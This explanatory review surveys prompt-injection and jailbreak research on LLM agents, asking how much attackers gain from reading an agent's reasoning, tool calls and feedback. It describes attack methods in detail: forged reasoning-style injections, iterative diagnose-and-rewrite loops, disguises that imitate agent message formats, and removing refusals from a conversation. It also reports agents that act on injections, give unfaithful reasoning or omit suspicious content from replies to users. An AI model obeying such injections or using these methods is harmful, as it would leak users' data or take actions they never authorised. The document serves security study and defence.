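The researchers attacked an email assistant running on GPT-4o using only the token probabilities that OpenAI returned. A hostile email got the assistant to disclose the contents of recent messages, despite instructions not to reveal private information. A developer testing their own agent can request these probabilities, but someone with an ordinary account on an email product usually can't. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the missing probabilities with a model on the attacker's own machine. But their attacker can also plant entries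 in the agent's memory, which few outsiders could do.

UDora succeeded using probabilities, which were a poor guide in Google's tests on Gemini. What each attack scored might partly explain the difference. Google's attacks scored a whole tool call, while UDora scores only the tool's name at the points where the agent is most likely to mention it. UDora's targets were also far weaker than Gemini.

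### Copying the model's voice

Reasoning text can help even an attacker who copies only its style. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) showed this with jailbreaks. The researchers studied the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed when OpenAI's o1 model handled harmless requests, wrote imitations of it and submitted them with harmful requests. The model tended to continue from the imitation instead of examining the request.

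On 50 dangerous requests presented as teaching material, the attack raised the success rate against o1 from 0.8% to 94.6%. The same imitations succeeded 98% of the time against o3-mini, even though the version Kuo and colleagues tested displayed no reasoning. Hiding one model's reasoning gave little protection while a related model still showed its own. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are less informative because those models complied in 79% and 92% of attempts without the imitations.

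These models are now several generations old, and the main American providers now withhold raw reasoning by default. When Kuo and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI had already begun to blank out o3-mini's displayed reasoning for some dangerous requests. Related jailbreaks have continued to appear. *AutoRAN* (2025) automates the hijacking of a model's safety reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues pad harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving, and report success rates of 94% to 100% on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Since the padding isn't copied from the target's own reasoning, hiding that reasoning would not obviously prevent the attack.

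*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from jailbreaks to agents. The researchers hid text in a business document and asked an agent to summarise the document. The hidden text was meant to make the agent either open a connection through which an outsider could read secrets on its machine, or add a backdoor to some code. They wrote one version as an ordinary instruction, one in the target model's own style of reasoning, and one in the style of a different model. They tried each version with and without the markers that normally separate reasoning from other text.

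The ordinary instruction never worked. Text in the model's own style, with the markers, worked on MiniMax-M2.5 in 42% of runs for the connection and 50% for the backdoor. Without the markers, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. On GLM-5.2, text in its own style with the markers worked in only 16% and 0% of runs. GLM's style worked on MiniMax in 20% and 14% of runs, but MiniMax's style hardly ever worked on GLM. Illendula and colleagues tested one text for each style and task, running it 50 times, so particular wordings may account for some of these differences.

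The imitations were also harder for the user to notice. MiniMax's final reply almost always mentioned the suspicious content when the injection was an ordinary instruction, but omitted it in about 70% of runs when the injection was written in MiniMax's own style with the markers.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers the explanation that models recognise their own reasoning partly by its style, even though the software labels it separately. The researchers measured how strongly a model's internal activity marked each passage as its own reasoning. Text from users scored close to 0% and genuine reasoning averaged 75%. Forged reasoning scored higher than genuine reasoning, and attacks with higher scores succeeded more often.

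An attacker needs samples to imitate how a model writes its reasoning, but they don't have to come from the victim or the product under attack. Both models in the agent tests are open-weight, so anyone can run them and collect as much reasoning as they like. For a closed model, the attacker would have to rely on whatever reasoning the provider displays or on another model that writes in a similar style. The weak transfer from MiniMax to GLM suggests that substituting another model is unreliable.

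### What if the stated reasons are wrong?

In the toy example with ten features, some of the agent's objections could be wrong. Real models also give reasons that don't reflect what drives their behaviour. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes experiments in which researchers slipped the answer to a question into the prompt. Models often adopted the answer and invented a derivation for it without mentioning the hint. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked a small model for a haiku about a quark, and researchers planted the concept of antibiotics in the model. The model wrongly reasoned that the user had corrected themselves and now wanted a haiku about antibiotics.

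This kind of unfaithful reasoning is more likely in some situations than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles that came with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Puzzle hints differ from injections, but if the pattern carries over, agents will disclose what persuaded them less often than what put them off, which is mostly what an attacker needs to know after a failed attempt.

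Jia and colleagues provide more direct evidence for injections. They replayed tasks from AgentDojo up to the moment when the agent read the injection, then let it continue several times from the same point. If the agent decided on reading, each situation would lead to compliance either always or never. They measured how near the agent came to this with

V = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)),

where *p* is the chance of compliance in a given situation, Var(*p*) is how much that chance varies between situations, and *m* is its average. V is 1 if the injection's fate depends only on the situation, and 0 if every situation carries the same chance.

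For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, V was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. If an agent faced two equally common situations and complied 98% of the time in one and 2% in the other, V would be 0.48² / 0.25, or about 0.92. With rates of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.64. So the outcome of the same injection in the same situation varied noticeably more with reasoning on.

The researchers then cut the reasoning off partway and had the agent continue from there. In banking tasks where the outcome varied, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for about 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% accounted for about 62%. The written reasoning affected what the agent did next, so it was not merely an explanation of a decision already made.

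The agent's reasoning can still be a poor guide to how close it came to complying. The agent discussed the injection in its reasoning in nearly half of the runs where it resisted and in most of those where it complied, usually early on. As Jia and colleagues put it, "Noticing is not deciding." In one run, the first half of the reasoning was about finding last month's bill. It concluded that the user's message was unclear and never mentioned passwords. The agent then changed the account password, as the injection had instructed, and did the same in all four continuations from the halfway point. Six language models that read the first half all rated compliance as very unlikely. An attacker has an easier task because they can read the whole trace after the run, but a trace like this would still tell them little about why the injection worked.

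An agent's explanation can help an attacker write a better injection even if it is false. Suppose Comet blamed the reassurance banner in round one when the real problem was the page's amateurish look. Removing the banner would not have helped, but redesigning the page in response to the same warning would have. Even when the agent gives a false reason for rejecting an instruction, the attacker learns that the agent read it.

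An agent's explanation is more misleading to an attacker when the real obstacle is something the model can't report. For example, a separate filter may block a tool call while the agent gives its own reason for the failure. An attacker who responds to that reason would do nothing about the filter. A model that gives a stock objection to anything suspicious could mislead the attacker in the same way.

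How quickly an attacker discovers such a mistake depends on how often they can test. Suppose a rewrite raises an injection's chance of success from 10% to 30%, and the attacker tries the old and new versions once each. The new version will do better 27% of the time and the old one 7% of the time. The other 66% of the time, both succeed or both fail, so the attacker learns nothing about which is better. That is when they are most tempted to rely on the agent's explanation, and they have no good way to check it. With 50 tries of each version, they could expect about 15 successes against 5 and would usually see whether the advice had worked. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a bigger problem for an attacker with a few attempts at a live target than for one who can rehearse on an account of their own.

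Sometimes an agent doesn't explain its actions. In one of the web tests in *It's a TRAP!*, GPT-5 followed an injection without writing any reasoning, possibly because the injected text asked it to keep its narration brief. Its click was the only evidence of what had happened.

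## What do tool calls and tool outputs give away?

A trace still contains a lot of information without the reasoning. In the inbox example, a product that hides steps 1 and 6 but displays a history of tool use still shows both tool calls, everything the tools returned and the final reply. The sender of the delivery notice can rehearse the attack on their own account and read all of this.

### The inbox run without its reasoning

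The tool calls show some of the assistant's tools and how it uses them. `list_messages` takes a folder and a status, and `read_messages` takes message identifiers. This run doesn't show whether the assistant can forward mail, but the sender could ask it to forward something harmless and see which tool it calls and with what arguments. The sender can then write an injection that requests an action the assistant can carry out.

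The order of the calls also helps an attacker. This assistant lists senders and subject lines first, then opens all three messages. Another might open only messages that look important, so whether it read the hidden instruction would depend on the subject line.

Tool outputs record what reached the model, which may differ from what the sender wrote. Agent software may strip formatting or shorten long messages. In the injection tests in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the software cut tool outputs to 2,000 characters. A sender who had put an instruction past that limit would find it missing from the output.

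The table lists five ways the attack could fail and what the sender could work out from the tool history.

| Tool history | Where the attack failed | What the sender might change |
|---|---|---|
| `list_messages`, then the final reply | The agent never opened the notice | Subject line or sender name |
| `read_messages`, but the output lacks the hidden line | The software removed the line or cut it off | Position or format of the line |
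| `read_messages` with the line in the output, then the final reply | The agent read the line and didn't act on it | Wording or pretext |
| `read_messages`, a search for bank statements, then the final reply | The agent began to comply and stopped before sending | The request to send |
| A forwarding call that returned an error | The agent complied but got the arguments wrong | The details of the request |

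The run in the example matches the third row, where the missing reasoning matters most. The sender knows that the agent read the instruction and did nothing, and the agent says in its final reply that the notice looked like spam. But the sender can't see the agent's reasons for ignoring the instruction.

In the other rows, the tool history is about as useful as an explanation, because it shows how far a failed attack got. Suppose the agent opens the notice half the time, searches for the statement in 20% of those runs, and forwards it in 10% of the runs where it searches. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time. A subject line that gets the agent to open every notice would double that to 2%. If the sender tried each version ten times and saw only whether a statement arrived, there would be about a three in four chance that neither version succeeded. The tool history would show about five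 opened notices for the old subject line and ten for the new one.

### Requests that fit the task

An attacker who can see what the agent is working on can also ask for something that looks like part of the task. Models often check whether an action fits the user's request. If the user asked for an inbox summary, forwarding a bank statement doesn't fit, but marking a message as read is much closer to what an email assistant normally does.

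*AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to order a top-rated black coffee for 6 pm. The agent confirms the user's location, searches for cafés and reads reviews from an outside service, where the attacker has planted an injection. The agent rejects an injected instruction to delete files because that has nothing to do with coffee, but it follows one to transfer money, which could pass for payment.

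AdapTools automates the choice of a fitting action. In this part of the attack, the attacker runs an outside service that the agent uses and sees only which tool the agent called last. Using records of harmless runs, the researchers counted how often each tool followed each other tool. The estimated chance that tool *j* comes after tool *i* is

P(*j* | *i*) = (number of times *j* followed *i*) / (number of times any tool followed *i*).

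If a payment tool followed the review tool in 70 of 100 cases, the estimated probability that the payment tool comes next is 0.7. The attack predicts the most likely next tool, then picks the tool closest to it in meaning from a list of harmful tools. This raised the success rate from 21.4% to 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% on Qwen3-8B.

That is a modest gain from a small piece of information. But the method selects the harmful action as well as the wording, so it suits an attacker who will accept whatever harm fits the task. The sender of the delivery notice specifically wants a bank statement and would have to find a pretext for it.

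The size of the gain fits the researchers' breakdown of why older, fixed attacks failed on Qwen3-8B. The agent treated the requested action as unrelated to the task in only 8.7% of failures. It saw a security risk in 29.3%, and in another 9.9% the tool's arguments contained an error, which an attacker could spot without seeing the agent's reasoning.

The rest of AdapTools depends on reading the agent's reasoning. While the researchers prepare the attack, a model analyses the chain-of-thought from each failed attempt and writes a new strategy, usually for up to five rounds. On GPT-4.1, the finished attack succeeded 26.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the best rival method. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 60.6% and 29.6%. Without the tool selection, the attack still reached 21.4% on GPT-4.1 and 52.7% on Qwen3-8B, so most of its lead came from the strategies. Wang and colleagues didn't test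 how well the strategies would have worked if the model had written them without the chain-of-thought.

### IterInject

*IterInject*, from May 2026, automates the kind of diagnosis in the inbox table. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, assume an attacker who controls one source that the agent reads and can watch its tool calls and their results, but can't see inside the model. The attack repeats three steps:

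1. **Inject.** The attack software combines the attacker's goal with a disguise, such as a fake error message, and plants the text where the agent will read it.
2. **Diagnose.** A set of fixed rules checks whether the agent made the desired tool call, looks for words such as "sorry" or "malicious" in its reply, and checks for side effects such as a new file. The result is one of four labels: success (3 points), partial (2), detected (1) or ignored (0), with a short explanation.
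3. **Refine.** A language model receives the current text, the diagnosis and the history of earlier attempts, and writes a new version. If several versions in a row bring no improvement, the software moves on to another disguise.

The attack scores an agent that refuses the injection as closer to being compromised than one that never mentions it.

The researchers tested IterInject on 510 cases from AgentDojo and 248 from InjecAgent. The table compares IterInject with each benchmark's fixed attacks and with AgentVigil, the earlier attack whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded.

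| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, AgentVigil | AgentDojo, IterInject | InjecAgent, fixed | InjecAgent, AgentVigil | InjecAgent, IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 53.6% | 64.5% |

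IterInject's average lead over AgentVigil is about 4 percentage points on AgentDojo and 6 on InjecAgent. Some of that lead may not come from the diagnosis, because the two attacks also use different starting texts and rewriting methods, and may not have had the same number of tries. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild AgentVigil from its published description, and ran each test only once. On InjecAgent, the agents used the ReAct format, which normally includes a written thought before each action, so the attacker probably had some reasoning to read.

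On AgentDojo, 443 of the 633 successful attacks across the four models worked with the initial text and needed no feedback. The other 190 succeeded after an average of 2.3 rewrites and raised the overall success rate by about 9 percentage points.

Feedback mattered more when the attack had several steps. To steal data in InjecAgent, the attacker must get the agent to retrieve the information and then send it out. Against Qwen3.5-27B, IterInject completed both steps in 34% of cases without the history of earlier attempts and 60% with it. For attacks that needed only one harmful action, the history raised the success rate from 67% to 69%. The researchers say this is probably because the history lets the rewriting model keep track of which steps have worked. They didn't test a version that kept the history but reduced each diagnosis to pass or fail, so it is unknown how much the labels help.

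The researchers also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internals during 90 attacks. The model's confidence in its next output was high when an attack clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and much lower when it partly succeeded. A partial success may therefore be close to a full one, but the model's tool calls were no easier to change in those cases. When the researchers artificially strengthened the model's attention to the injected text, its tool calls changed in 40% of the partial successes and 47% of the failures.

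Across the four models, IterInject succeeded in 54% of AgentDojo's banking cases and 36% of its Slack cases, compared with 17% of the travel cases and 11% of the office cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that it did better in banking and Slack because the attacker's goals there look more like ordinary requests. This is plausible, but the four sets of cases also use different tools, which could explain the difference.

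Knowing an agent's tools doesn't help an attacker if the agent can't use them. When one of AgentDojo's optional defences filtered the agent's tools, IterInject, AgentVigil and the fixed attacks each succeeded 0.4% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the software only marked tool outputs as untrusted, IterInject still succeeded 18.8% of the time.

The best-known result in the paper concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ran MiniMax-M2.1 rather than an Anthropic model, and was set to approve every tool call automatically. The user asks the agent to summarise a file that contains the injection. IterInject fully succeeded on five of nine targets, while the plain instruction succeeded on one.

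The attack succeeded in all three attempts to leak information and in two of the three attempts to run something temporary. None of the three attempts to change files fully succeeded, though all made partial progress. One of the five successes only got the agent to print a chosen phrase. The attack could try up to 390 texts on each target, ten versions of each of 39 disguises. The successful network request needed nine versions of a disguise that presented it as a prerequisite for the user's task.

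Twelve of the disguises imitated Claude Code's internal message formats, which the researchers learned by intercepting its traffic. Excluding the phrase-printing target, these disguises worked in 8 of 96 combinations of disguise and target, compared with 5 of 216 for the general disguises. The numbers are small, but they suggest that knowing the details of an agent's formats can help an attacker.

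### Taking the trajectory away

None of these comparisons isolates what the attacker gains by watching the agent act. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with an ablation. Its attacker is a model that rewrites a failed test case up to three times. In the full version, the attacker reads the agent's tool calls, tool outputs and replies from earlier attempts. In a reduced version, it sees only its own earlier texts and a notice that they failed. In a third version, it makes three independent attempts.

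The table gives the share of initially refused cases in which each version eventually succeeded, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker.

| Target model | Independent attempts | Earlier texts and failure notices | Full trajectories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.2% | 37.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 45.7% | 47.3% | 52.2% |
| o4-mini | 37.6% | 49.6% | 55.8% |

Adding the trajectories raised the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points for all three models, with the number of attempts held constant. That is a useful gain for three rounds, but it amounts to a small number of cases. Out of 384 test cases per model, the trajectories produced about 14 extra successes against GPT-5-mini and about 8 against each of the others.

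The gain comes from more than tool calls, because the trajectories also include the agent's replies. In one example, the agent writes that it has found a phishing message. An attacker with an account would normally see that reply even if the product hid every other step. Zhou and colleagues also mixed hostile content with harmful requests from users, so their figures cover jailbreaks as well as injections.

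### Many rehearsals, one attempt

In most of these tests, the attacker can make repeated attempts on the actual target. The sender in the inbox example can practise at length but may have only one chance with the victim. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar case. The attacker practises on one set of tasks, then gets a single attempt at each task in another set, with no feedback.

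During practice, the attacker reads the agent's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. In AgentHazard, a set of tests where the attacker is the user, it also reads the agent's reasoning. In the other two sets, AgentDyn and DTap, it sees the state of the agent's environment after the attack instead of the reasoning.

The attacker uses the trace to test explanations. Before each attack, it writes down why it expects the attack to work and what behaviour would prove it wrong. It might propose, for instance, that the agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of checking credentials. If the agent checks who owns the account, the explanation fails. The system keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, one of them from a successful attack, and only if

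(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

An explanation confirmed in three of three tests scores 4/5, or 0.8, and passes, but one confirmed in three of six scores 4/8, or 0.5, and does not. The ownership explanation passed with eight confirmations and no refutations.

The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex with three Chinese open-weight models. The new attack's single attempts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search method and about 32% for IterInject, which also had only one attempt after its practice. But the attacks published with the three benchmarks averaged about 37%, so reusing them would have beaten every rival search method. On DTap, the published attacks also slightly beat the new one.

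Part of the lead also came from a stronger attacker model. The new method used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of its rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max. When the researchers switched their own method to the Qwen model, its success rate against DeepSeek on AgentHazard fell from 86% to 70%, level with IterInject. On AgentDyn, the new method still led with 34%, against 23% for the best rival in that comparison.

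AgentDyn is the most relevant of the three for an attacker without access to reasoning, because all of its attacks are indirect injections. The method succeeded there 25% of the time with Claude Code, about twice the best rival's rate, and 20% of the time with Codex, about three times the best rival's rate. But the attacker also knew the user's task, the available tools and the contents of the environment, which is far more than someone emailing a stranger could expect to know about their account.

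How the attacker uses the trace also matters. When Mao and colleagues removed the requirement to say in advance what would disprove an explanation, the attack success rate fell by 13 percentage points on average. The explanations also helped with defence, as patches aimed at the conditions they described cut the success rate on AgentHazard by 41 points, more than general safety filters did.

### The Arena and newer models

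The Gray Swan competition described earlier, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (first results March 2026), suggests that people can adapt even when they can read little of an agent's reasoning. The organisers switched off reasoning for ten of the 13 models, so contestants had to work mainly from what the agents did and wrote.

But they could also read the earlier conversation, and they knew which tool call they had to provoke, including its exact arguments. Dziemian and colleagues call this "more permissive than typical real-world conditions". A real attacker would first have to find out details such as the names of the tools or the identifier of the email to mark as read.

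Knowing the exact tool call seems to have helped attackers. When the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on other models, writing out the harmful tool call in the injection was one of the three strategies that transferred best. It worked about 30% of the time.

The success rate stayed roughly constant for most models during the competition, although several had sudden jumps, some of them when contestants discovered a template that worked widely. If feedback made contestants steadily better, the rate should have risen. But the lack of a rise is weak evidence against learning, because people joined at different times and could switch models and scenarios freely.

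Attackers appear to benefit from rehearsing on a strong model. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. In the rerun, 16% of the attacks worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan has held the Arena since late 2025, with rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios test for irreversible harm, such as deleted data and unintended payments. In November 2026, Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, described a further three-week contest against agents in commercial use.

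Reflection's report also has some of the most recent figures for open-weight models. Reflection adapted AgentDojo and AgentDyn to its own agent software and planted one fixed message in a tool output, written as if the user were asking the agent to carry out the attacker's goal first. It then reran each test with an added short policy that the agent should treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them.

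| Model | AgentDojo version | With policy | AgentDyn version | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
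| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The best open-weight models now resist this message almost completely. The attack failed in all 949 attempts against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the AgentDojo version, so its true success rate against that model is probably below about 0.3%. Nemotron's low figures are less impressive because it completed few tasks even without an attack.

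The message is a well-known template, though, and developers have had time to train against it. Reflection warns that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The fixed message worked on Reflection's own model, Beam, about 3% of the time. Reflection also commissioned tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios Shade could still find one that did.

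## Over many rounds, how much comes from feedback and how much from retrying?

An attacker with 200 attempts, like Shade, might succeed because it learns from each failure. It might also succeed by retrying alone, since an attack that works once in a hundred tries will usually work at least once in 200. Hiding the agent's steps would mainly slow down an attacker that learns, while a limit on attempts would also stop one that only retries.

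The balance between feedback and retrying depends partly on how the attacker gets many attempts. In a single conversation, the target can see the earlier turns, including its own refusals. If the attacker opens a new session for each attempt, only the attacker remembers the earlier ones. In a rehearsal, the attacker practises on a private copy or account and then makes one live attempt on the victim. Guardio's four rounds with the scam page were a rehearsal without the live attempt.

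### Fifteen fresh attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studied fresh attempts in 21 scenarios. Each scenario gives a model a job and lets an attacker write part of what the model reads. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker controls an author's reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the model accepts a paper whose scores are too low.

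The attacker is also a language model. After each failure, it reads the target's answer and the result of an automatic check, then writes a new version, for up to 15 rounds. The targets have no tools, so the attacker reads finished answers rather than a trace. The results are therefore more about feedback in general than about visible steps.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that had succeeded by a given round. The last column shows the share that would succeed through retrying alone if each try had an independent 1% chance of success.

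| By round | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrying at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.6% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 14.0% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success per try and *n* is the number of tries. Fifteen tries at 1% give 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 14%. Retrying alone could therefore account for the results against Opus and GPT-5.4, but not quite for those against Gemini. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which leads to the same conclusion.

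This comparison is fragile. Gemini's 1% comes from three successes in 315 first attempts. With a fourth, the formula would give about 17%, which is at least as high as the observed figure. Opus and GPT-5.4 had no first-round successes, and 1% is about the highest plausible rate for them. If their true rates were much lower, retrying would explain much less.

The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally hard, so it overstates how much retrying helps. Suppose the attacker had a 20% chance per try in one of the 21 scenarios and no chance in the others. The average success rate would still be about 1% on the first try, but 15 tries would raise it only to (1 − 0.8<sup>15</sup>) / 21, or 4.6%. The real scenarios did differ in difficulty, since six of the 21 never produced a success.

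On the other hand, the first round may understate what an attacker could do with one try. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development to favour tasks where attacks could succeed over several rounds, so they probably changed some that would have failed immediately. An attacker that expects more rounds also has reason to start with a probe instead of its best attempt.

The timing of the successes fits either explanation. Across the three targets, the attacker succeeded 3 times in the first round, 32 times in the next two rounds and 73 times in the remaining twelve. The rate rose to an average of 16 per round as soon as the attacker had read an answer, then fell to about six. The rise could be due to learning from the answers or to a weak first attempt.

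### Taking the attacker's memory away

Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback directly by comparing two attackers on three scenarios, with 15 tries per attack. They gave one attacker its earlier attempts, the target's answers and the results of the checks, and gave the other none of these. The attacker with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks, and the one without it succeeded in none.

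The memoryless attacker failed on all of its tries, about 540 in total. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would be only 0.4%. So on these scenarios, feedback clearly helped in a way that retrying could not.

However, the memoryless attacker couldn't see its own earlier texts either, so it may have written much the same opening 15 times. A person with only pass/fail feedback would at least remember what they had tried. The SIRAJ experiment described earlier included an attacker like that, and seeing full trajectories added only 5 to 8 percentage points. The benefit of the history also depended on the attacking model. With it, Opus succeeded in 11 of 18 attacks and GPT-5.4 in 2 of 18. Two of these 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

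Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, separated the effects of memory and repetition in jailbreaks within a single conversation. One model writes the attacker's messages, and another scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden content it contains. If a turn doesn't beat the best score so far, the attack software deletes it from the conversation and tries again. It can delete turns because it assembles each prompt itself. The target then no longer sees its refusal, but the attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed.

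The researchers compared four versions, each with up to five runs per task and 20 queries per run.

| What happens to a failed turn | Tasks where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Target forgets it; attacker keeps a summary | 51.1% |
| Target forgets it; attacker receives the scoring model's explanation | 48.3% |
| Both forget it | 36.1% |
| Target still sees it; attacker keeps a summary | 35.6% |

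With the number of queries fixed, keeping a record of failed attempts raised the attacker's success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points. The record helped only when those attempts were removed from the target's conversation, since a refusal left there seems to make the next refusal more likely.

The explanations came from the scoring model, which based them on the target's replies. The attacker never saw the target's private reasoning, so hiding it would not have removed this feedback.

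The scores were mostly useful for judging whether the target had begun to engage. On one of the two test sets, conversations that got above the lowest band of scores, 0 to 20, were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases added little. This qualifies the ten-feature calculation, in which every bit of partial credit brought the attacker closer.

These results are for older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The other test set appears to have only 15 tasks, each worth more than three points in the averages, so the gap between 51.1% and 48.3% is less than one task and isn't meaningful. The gap of 12 to 15 points is more convincing, though it also comes from a small number of tasks.

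Jain and colleagues found that a target's memory can also protect it when the attacker controls only content. When they let the target see the earlier rounds, without changing the attacker's instructions, the number of successful attacks fell from 31 of 54 to 17. Nearly all of the drop came from a scenario about meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Memory made little or no difference in the other two scenarios.

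Other work on jailbreaks gives feedback a smaller role. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave five published attacks the same number of turns and retries, and some lost much of their advantage. In tests that replaced one component at a time, the method of writing messages mattered most, while rewriting failed messages brought moderate gains. Repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could do as well as more elaborate ways of finding new strategies. But some of the methods for writing messages also use the target's earlier replies, so the gain from rewriting is only part of the gain from feedback.

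### LoopTrap

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies feedback to injections that keep an agent working after it has finished its task, which can run up a large computing bill. The paper counts an attack as successful if the agent takes at least twice its usual number of steps. After a failure, a model reads the agent's reasoning and actions, diagnoses what went wrong and suggests a change. When an attack succeeds, the software turns it into a reusable template for other tasks.

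Across eight models, LoopTrap succeeded 86.3% of the time. Without the diagnoses, the rate fell by 6.2 percentage points, but the researchers removed them by allowing one attempt per episode instead of up to three. The drop therefore includes the effect of both losing feedback and losing retries, and the contribution of the diagnoses alone could be much smaller.

Removing the library of templates gives a somewhat cleaner comparison because it doesn't reduce the number of attempts. It led to a drop of 7.9 points, and the gap widened as the attacks went on. This suggests an attacker can gain as much by carrying lessons from one task to another as by studying each failure as it happens.

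LoopTrap also did better than repeating a fixed strategy. The best fixed strategy for each model succeeded on 71.7% of tasks in the first of 20 episodes, and the other 19 episodes did not raise that rate. LoopTrap reached 79% after five episodes and its final rate after 16.

### When plain retrying works

Repeating an identical injection can still help, because an agent may respond differently each time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The injections succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI repeated each one 25 times.

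Making 25 attempts without feedback raised the success rate from 57% to 80%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If every attempt in every case had had an independent 57% chance, almost all cases would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The 80% rate therefore implies that some cases were close to hopeless however often the attacker tried.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar split in jailbreaks. One group of requests worked on nearly every try, while a long tail rarely worked, and many never did in 100 tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by treating each request's chance of success as a draw from a probability distribution, instead of using one average for all of them.

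Retrying helps quickly where an injection already works some of the time, and then stops helping. To succeed in the remaining cases, the attacker has to change the text, using something such as feedback or someone else's successful attack to decide how.

Attacks developed with feedback from one model can also work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by Gray Swan in spring 2025, whose organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks, including jailbreaks and injections, and tried them on 19 models. A single attack caused the intended violation in 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the competition. No one adapted the attacks to the new targets, so all the feedback behind them came from the models that contestants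 had practised on.

### One live attempt

CAISI also tested attacks prepared in advance. Its staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new injections for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings. The 70-point gain is much larger than the 23 points from repetition, but it reflects the red-teamers' skill as well as what they learned from the agent.

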